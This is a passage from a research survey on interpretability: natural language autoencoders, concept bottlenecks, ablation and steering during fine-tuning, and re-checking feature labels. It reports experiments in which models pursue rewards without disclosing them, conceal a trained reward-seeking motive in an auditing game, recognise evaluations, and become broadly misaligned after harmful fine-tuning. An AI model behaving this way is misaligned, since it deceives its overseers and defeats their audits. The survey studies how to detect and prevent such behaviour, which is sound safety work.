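Boosting the word "mouse" might have been enough to produce this result, so a second experiment avoided naming the desired output. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then had the user ask for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed the reward to a penalty in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. However, the original behaviour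 was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

These experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor turns words into directions that affect the model as expected. But adding a "mouse" direction might change the rhyme even if the model had never planned one and the verbalizer's mention of a rabbit was wrong. Repeating the edit at tokens where the description contains no rhyme would help show whether the model had planned one. The best independent evidence for the plan so far comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who had earlier found the same planning in Claude Haiku 3.5 using other methods.

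### What the descriptions get wrong

NLA descriptions also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to pick out each description's claims about the input text and check them against the text. They report a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

The descriptions were right more often about the general theme of a passage than about names or quotations, and most of their false claims were at least related to the passage. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by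 other methods.

All these checks concern claims about the text the model read. A claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader can't be checked this way, because there is no passage to compare it with. Such claims could be false more or less often than claims about the text.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the test itself. Suppose an activation is described as responding to apologetic words such as "sorry" and representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to rebuild the activation. Researchers could then delete the part about softening bad news without lowering the score. If they instead replaced it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score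 would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

A description can be specific enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about its role in the model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Yet simple linear probes were better than the system at classifying the same activations.

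The rate of false claims stayed flat during training, which also supports the objection. One might have expected training to remove false claims gradually, because deleting one from a description harmed the reconstruction less than deleting a true claim. Deleting a false but related claim also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right region of activation space, since naming the wrong Korean chronicle still points to Korean history.

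They accept the steering results but interpret them more cautiously. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" moved the reconstruction, and the model's behaviour then showed that the direction mattered. That evidence came from the steering, and the reconstruction score would have been the same without the steering. The result also does not show whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, a memory of the instructions, or a tendency towards even numbers.

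This matters most when there is no independent check. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The rate fell or stayed level when researchers made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would probably behave in the same way. These results therefore support the claim that the model distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use, but not the stronger claim that it believes it is being tested.

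Researchers tested NLAs in an auditing game where they knew the answer, because they had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that automated auditors with an NLA identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while auditors with other tools did so less than 3% of the time. This advantage is useful in practice, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have supplied some of the answer from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation.

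The objection is right that the reconstruction score can't show that a description is true. But the objection doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false, and the search for faulty training data shows that they can be useful before anyone verifies them. Šekrst and Geld propose editing each claim about an activation's role and measuring whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim stays marked as unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Because the reconstructor supplies the steering vector, they would also need to try the same edit on activations from unrelated texts.

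### Longer training can hurt

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to reconstruct activations better does not always improve its descriptions of what a model is doing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the NLA got worse at revealing when an author had written a passage and which technique the model had used on a maths problem.

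A likely reason is that a description has limited space. An auditor may learn how the model solved the problem from "Using Vieta's formula", but quoting the end of the question may be more useful for rebuilding the activation. One version of the NLA, which received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

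Another test was whether the NLA's description could show if a hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. Bazzani and Mossing ran the last question again without the mark to find out whether the mark had influenced the answer, and a judge model tried to infer this from the NLA's description. Scores stayed flat after the first 100 steps, and none of the improvements to the NLA clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a translator can't replace the counterfactual tests used on self-explanations.

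Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding accuracy directly. A judge model scored each description's claims by comparing them with the text and its likely continuations. When used throughout training, this reward reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. For a passage announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy wrote "likely university setting". The reward worked much better when added only for a final 50 steps. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and descriptions only slightly vaguer, though the NLA lost some sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected.

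The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it had no way to check them. These are the claims that worry Šekrst and Geld, and they do not affect the reward.

### Which contents can a model put into words?

A translator might also fail because some of what a model computes can't be put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a model can report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

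MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures an activation's effect on the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.) If strengthening a direction in the activations tends to make the word "France" more likely later on, that direction represents something the model is ready to output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

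According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the work, the model can use "France" in the J-space to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. Fluent speech, simple recall and grammar apparently don't depend on the J-space. If this is right, a model may be unable to report much of what shapes its text, even if it answers honestly.

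A separate translator might recover some of this content. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations may have contained information that Qwen couldn't normally report. But the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions is also a language model and may have worked out some of the answers itself.

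The choice of layer also limits what an NLA can find. In the auditing game, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms for the hidden motive, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits resulting from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that no verbalizer could express some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even though other methods might detect it. A description that doesn't mention a motive is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks one.

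### Reusing a translator after fine-tuning

Training an NLA is expensive, so developers would like to keep using the same one after fine-tuning a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs built for four open models on 20 lightly fine-tuned versions of each model, each trained to conceal a different word. The table shows how far fine-tuning moved the activations and how much the FVE changed. An activation shift of 1 would be about as large as the usual spread among neutral prompts.

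| Original model | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, same prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The NLAs for the three smaller models worked about as well as before, or slightly better. Llama's NLA lost much more FVE, especially on prompts about the secret, but it had started high enough to remain comparable with Qwen's. The original Qwen NLA was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been heavily fine-tuned on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

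Like a frozen SAE, an old NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions are outdated. If the "polite request" direction now makes the customer-service model offer discounts, the old NLA could still translate it as "polite request" and reconstruct the activation perfectly.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used the NLAs to describe what fine-tuning had changed. They gave both versions of a model the same prompt, subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The NLAs had never been trained on differences, so the researchers first checked that they could describe the results of arithmetic on activations. For analogies such as king − man + woman, the descriptions contained the right word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves.

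For most of the models with a secret word, the description of the difference included that word. The clearest signal often came from tokens before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. Comparing descriptions across models was an important control, because "book" and "song" appeared in descriptions of nearly every model and were therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding either word.

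The NLA did less well on Qwen models that harmful fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. An automated judge graded how well each method identified the fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines several older techniques | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Questioning the models, with no access to activations | 1.80 |

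The NLA's descriptions usually began with the text's style and format, such as a blog article, and mentioned the risky financial advice only in passing. The judge mistook the repeated remarks about format for the main finding.

Further training on differences helped in some cases. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a bonus to the reward when a description contained the secret word. On models it hadn't trained on, the Qwen NLA then named the word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, while the Gemma 3 12B NLA improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. But the bonus makes labelled answers necessary again, and a developer investigating an unfamiliar change to a model doesn't have them.

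## Can training be designed to keep concepts and their labels stable?

If training didn't change a feature like "polite request", developers wouldn't have to keep working out what it means. Researchers have designed training methods that make a model's concepts more like human ones, tie those concepts to names, or block a particular unwanted change. Each method constrains only part of what a label depends on, so developers still have to check their labels after training.

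### Training on human similarity judgments

The largest experiment of this kind used vision models, not language models. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from the observation that vision models represent dog breeds much as people do but are worse at broad distinctions. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. They corrected this in four steps:

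1. They adjusted a large vision model, the teacher, to predict people's choices in the odd-one-out task. The data came from a collection of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, about photographs of 1,854 objects.
2. They used the teacher to sort about 1.3 million other photographs into 500 clusters, then drew 10 million sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, the teacher estimated how likely people were to find each pair the most similar.
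4. They fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The adjustment in step 1 replaces each activation $x$ with $Wx+b$, using the same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for every image. A penalty keeps $W$ close to a plain rescaling, which helps preserve the teacher's nearest neighbours. The similarity $S$ of two images is the dot product of their activations, and the probability that images $a$ and $b$ are the closest pair in a set with $c$ is

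$$P(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}}+e^{S_{ac}}+e^{S_{bc}}}$$

Suppose a student gives lizard and cactus a similarity of 2, lizard and dog 1, and dog and cactus 0. The probabilities of choosing each pair are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the teacher estimates that 70% of people would pair the lizard with the dog, training moves those two closer together.

The student models improved most on broad distinctions. Their agreement with people's majority choice on the broad sets rose from 36–57% before training to 66–69% afterwards. This is higher than the 62% agreement between people, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority. The models' uncertainty also matched people's hesitation more closely. On broad sets, its correlation with human response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

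The training generally helped with other tasks too. When the models classified images given only one example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgments contain errors and vary between cultures, so closer agreement with people isn't always desirable.

They expect language models to have similar problems with broad structure, but did not test this. The method might need changing for language models, which already separate broad categories fairly well but match people poorly on typicality. Training on sets of three, with two items from one cluster and one from another, mostly teaches a model the boundaries between clusters. A model would need sets drawn entirely from within the bird category to learn that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

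The closest experiment on language models used ratings of sensory and bodily experience instead of similarity judgments. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on people's English ratings raised a model's average similarity to human ratings from 0.16 to 0.41. Fine-tuning in a question-and-answer format barely helped, so some of the gain could be skill at the rating task. The training also changed which concepts matched people best, so developers can't assume that concepts that matched well before training still will.

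Ordinary instruction tuning may make models' similarity judgments more like people's, though it isn't designed to. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that the activations of instruction-tuned models generally matched human judgments better than the activations of their pre-trained versions did. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, 2025) compared more than 75 models on the odd-one-out task and found that instruction tuning was among the strongest predictors of agreement with people.

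Even perfect agreement on similarity wouldn't guarantee that old feature labels stay accurate. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves the dot products between them unchanged, but a probe or sparse autoencoder trained before the rotation would then read the wrong directions. Later training can also undo the agreement, since nothing maintains it once the similarity training ends.

### Concept bottlenecks

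A concept bottleneck builds named concepts into a model from the start. In the original design, from 2020, one network scores each input on a list of concepts, and a second predicts the output from those scores alone. Training needs examples that people have labelled for every concept, and it penalises wrong concept scores as well as wrong predictions.

The concepts can still carry information not covered by their names, a problem called leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model for customer service scores messages for "polite" and sets the length of its reply, in words, to 1,000 times the score minus 800. It gives courteous messages 0.90 if the customer is likely to stay and 0.97 if the customer is likely to leave. Both scores correctly classify the messages as polite, but the replies are 100 words long for customers likely to stay and 170 for those likely to leave. Someone who reads only the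 concept's name would think politeness explained the difference.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to graded scores like these. Passing on only "yes" or "no" would prevent this kind of leakage but discard the model's confidence. Training the two networks together makes leakage more likely because the prediction error then also changes the concept scores. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), joint training caused significant leakage even when researchers had removed the correlations between concepts.

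Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict "male". The paper measures leakage by taking the concepts least related to the answer and training two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's concept scores. If the true labels give an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.50 and the model's scores give 0.80, the model's scores contain information about the answer that isn't part of the concepts.

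Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Hand-labelling its training text would have been impossible, so they extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to mark them in over a trillion tokens. The model's score for each possible output token $y$ is a sum:

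$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the named concepts don't cover. If "payments" contributes 1.0 to the score for "refund", removing it lowers the score by exactly 1.0. An SAE trained on a finished model can't guarantee this.

The sum gives the exact size of a concept's effect but doesn't guarantee that the concept is named correctly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a "sports" concept could also encode gender, and the sum would still be exact. Their design includes a channel for unnamed information, so training is less likely to push that information into the named concepts. Training also pushes this channel's directions to be perpendicular to the named ones, but activations along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. The labels also contain any mistakes the annotator made.

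The bottleneck appears to reduce a model's ability only slightly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because the models differ in many other ways. Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence from smaller models they trained with and without a bottleneck, over a thousandfold range of compute. The bottleneck made the models slightly worse, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, and larger models relied more on the named concepts. Fine-tuning such a model without the concept labels would remove the training signal that tied the concept scores to their names.

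### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Someone fine-tuning an existing model can't redesign it around named concepts, but may know of one concept that training shouldn't strengthen. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this purpose in 2025. It removes the concept's directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning:

$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept. For example, if the only column is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the activation $h=(2,\,1)$ extends 2 units along $v$. Subtracting $2v$ leaves $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. Since the model can't use the concept during training, the training examples can't reinforce its use.

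Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He ran the original model on identical answers, preceded by a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and found the directions that best captured the differences between the activations. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. Removing the directions during training reduced the rate to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

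The narrow behaviour the model was being trained on, giving bad advice, also fell from 90% of answers to zero. Nadaf scored this behaviour and the broad misalignment on the same alignment scale, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost an unrelated ability. The model's answers became more coherent, but the experiment can't show whether the method removed a misaligned character or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

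A clearer test of this drawback pairs the unwanted trait with an unrelated, wanted one. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this in nine setups. In one, the training examples gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn only the French. On average, CAFT had a worse trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one than preventative steering, which adds the unwanted concept instead of removing it. The results varied widely between setups, so the average is a weak guide to any particular case.

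### Adding a concept so that training doesn't

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, made one for "evil" by giving a model the same questions with an evil and a helpful system prompt and subtracting the average activations:

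$$e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_{\text{evil}}(q_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_{\text{helpful}}(q_i),\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha e$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly they add the vector. In a simplified case, suppose the model would have to move 3 units towards "evil" to reproduce some harmful training examples. If the vector already supplies 3 units, the weights don't have to change in that direction. If it supplies 5, training may move the weights 2 units the other way, so the model ends up less evil than before once they remove the vector.

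Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four kinds of harmful examples and measured how often its answers were misaligned, both on general questions and on the topic of the training:

| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, with steering | Same topic, ordinary training | Same topic, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
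| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering nearly eliminated the broad misalignment. It also stopped the model from fully learning the behaviour in the training examples, except when those examples were code. That is welcome when the examples are harmful, but it shows that the steering vector affects more than broad generalisation.

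In supervised fine-tuning on harmless tasks, steering interfered little with learning. For example, when the researchers gave arithmetic signs new meanings, the model learned them about as well as usual with steering, but with the KL penalty they tried, it learned none of them.

Steering hurt accuracy in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school maths from 66% to 91%. When the model was trained with a weak evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model trains on its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector makes those answers worse.

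Subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning can also backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which it raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction. The result comes from a single run on one 7-billion-parameter model, but it fits the explanation of why adding the vector helps.

### Holding one feature in place

CAFT and preventative steering are designed to prevent an unwanted trait, not to preserve a useful feature. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) comes closer to preserving one. Its method records how far each training example's activations extend along the refusal direction before fine-tuning, then penalises changes in that value:

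$$z=r^{\top}x$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction and $x$ an activation. The direction drifted most sharply early in training, so the method pays particular attention to that stage. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a one-sided penalty, which applies only when fine-tuning strengthens selected features in the direction associated with misalignment.

These penalties apply only to the fine-tuning examples, so if none of those are harmful requests, the values for harmful requests could still change. Later layers could also learn to use the same value differently, as in the idealised case where a model's outputs change while its features stay the same.

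All of these methods depend on first finding the right direction, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its map of persona vectors still holds after fine-tuning.

A trait can also seem to be gone when it has only become conditional. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied other common remedies, including further training on harmless data. The models behaved well on standard questions, but the misalignment returned when the questions contained cues from the harmful training. Nadaf tests for hidden traits by adding the trait's directions back in increasing amounts. After he edited the directions out of a model's weights, it took no more of them to bring back the misalignment than before the edit. A developer who measured only the model's usual behaviour could miss this.

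### Re-checking a label: an example

Developers can also let features change and update the labels to match. The check below, for the "polite request" feature from the customer-service model, combines steps that researchers have used separately. All the numbers are invented.

The developer first writes 400 requests and keeps them for every future check. Half are polite and half are curt. Within each half, 100 come from customers who are likely to stay and 100 from customers who are likely to leave. She runs them through the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same frozen SAE and the same cut-off for counting the feature as active:

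| Requests | Active before | Active after |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, likely to stay | 92 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Polite, likely to leave | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Curt, likely to stay | 5 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Curt, likely to leave | 7 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

She scores the label by precision, the share of requests activating the feature that are polite, and recall, the share of polite requests that activate it. Before training, precision is 182/194 (94%) and recall is 182/200 (91%). After training, precision is 124/212 (58%) and recall is 124/200 (62%). She also tries other cut-offs, in case the feature has only become stronger or weaker, but none restores both scores.

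The result depends on the mix of requests tested. If she had tested only polite customers who were leaving and curt customers who were staying, precision would have been 95% before and 94% after. The label would have seemed fine, because politeness and leaving always occurred together in the test.

"Customer likely to leave" fits the new results better, with a precision of 176/212, or 83%, and a recall of 176/200, or 88%. To test the feature's effect as well, she adds its direction to the activations while the model answers 100 neutral messages. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which strengthening a neuron labelled "work" made a model's stories mention work much more. She scores courtesy from 0 to 2:

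| Effect on replies | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, without and with the feature added | 0.9 → 1.5 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| Replies offering a discount, without and with | 2% → 3% | 4% → 61% |

Adding a random direction of the same length to the fine-tuned model raises discounts only to 5%, so the effect isn't due to disturbing the model in general. Because a large enough change can turn any reply into nonsense, she also scores fluency, as *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) does in its steering tests, and finds that it hardly changes.

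Before starting, she had set a pass mark of 80% for both precision and recall, and required the causal effect to fit the label. The possible decisions are:

- **Keep** the label if it passes both tests.
- **Rewrite** it if a new description passes on fresh requests. If only the effect has changed, she keeps the description of what activates the feature and rewrites the description of what it does.
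- **Drop** it if no description passes, and stop using the feature in reports or monitoring.

The label "polite request" fails. She tests a new label, "customer likely to leave", on 400 new requests because she chose it after seeing the old results. It has 81% precision and 85% recall, so she updates the label and records that the feature now promotes discounts.

The fixed requests can't show whether the feature has also started responding to something they don't contain, such as reports of fraud, so she also reads the recent messages that activate it most strongly. A developer would probably start with the few features that people rely on, because doing all this for every feature in an SAE would take a lot of work.

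### What each method leaves free to drift

| Method | What it holds fixed | What can still drift |
|---|---|---|
| Training on similarity judgments | Which items are alike, during that training | The directions of features, their effects, and similarities in later training |
| Concept bottleneck | The list of names and how each concept's score enters the output | What else a named concept carries, and the unnamed remainder |
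| CAFT and preventative steering | Pressure to learn one chosen trait | Every other feature, and the same trait through another route |
| Re-checking labels | The test requests and the pass mark | The model itself, including any content the tests omit |

Re-checking is the only method here that doesn't change the model, so developers can combine it with any of the others. A concept bottleneck needs re-checking as much as an SAE does, because its names are designed to stay the same and would do so even if their meanings changed. The test messages should differ from the training messages. Otherwise a feature could pass because training held it in place on those messages, even if it changed on the ones customers send.
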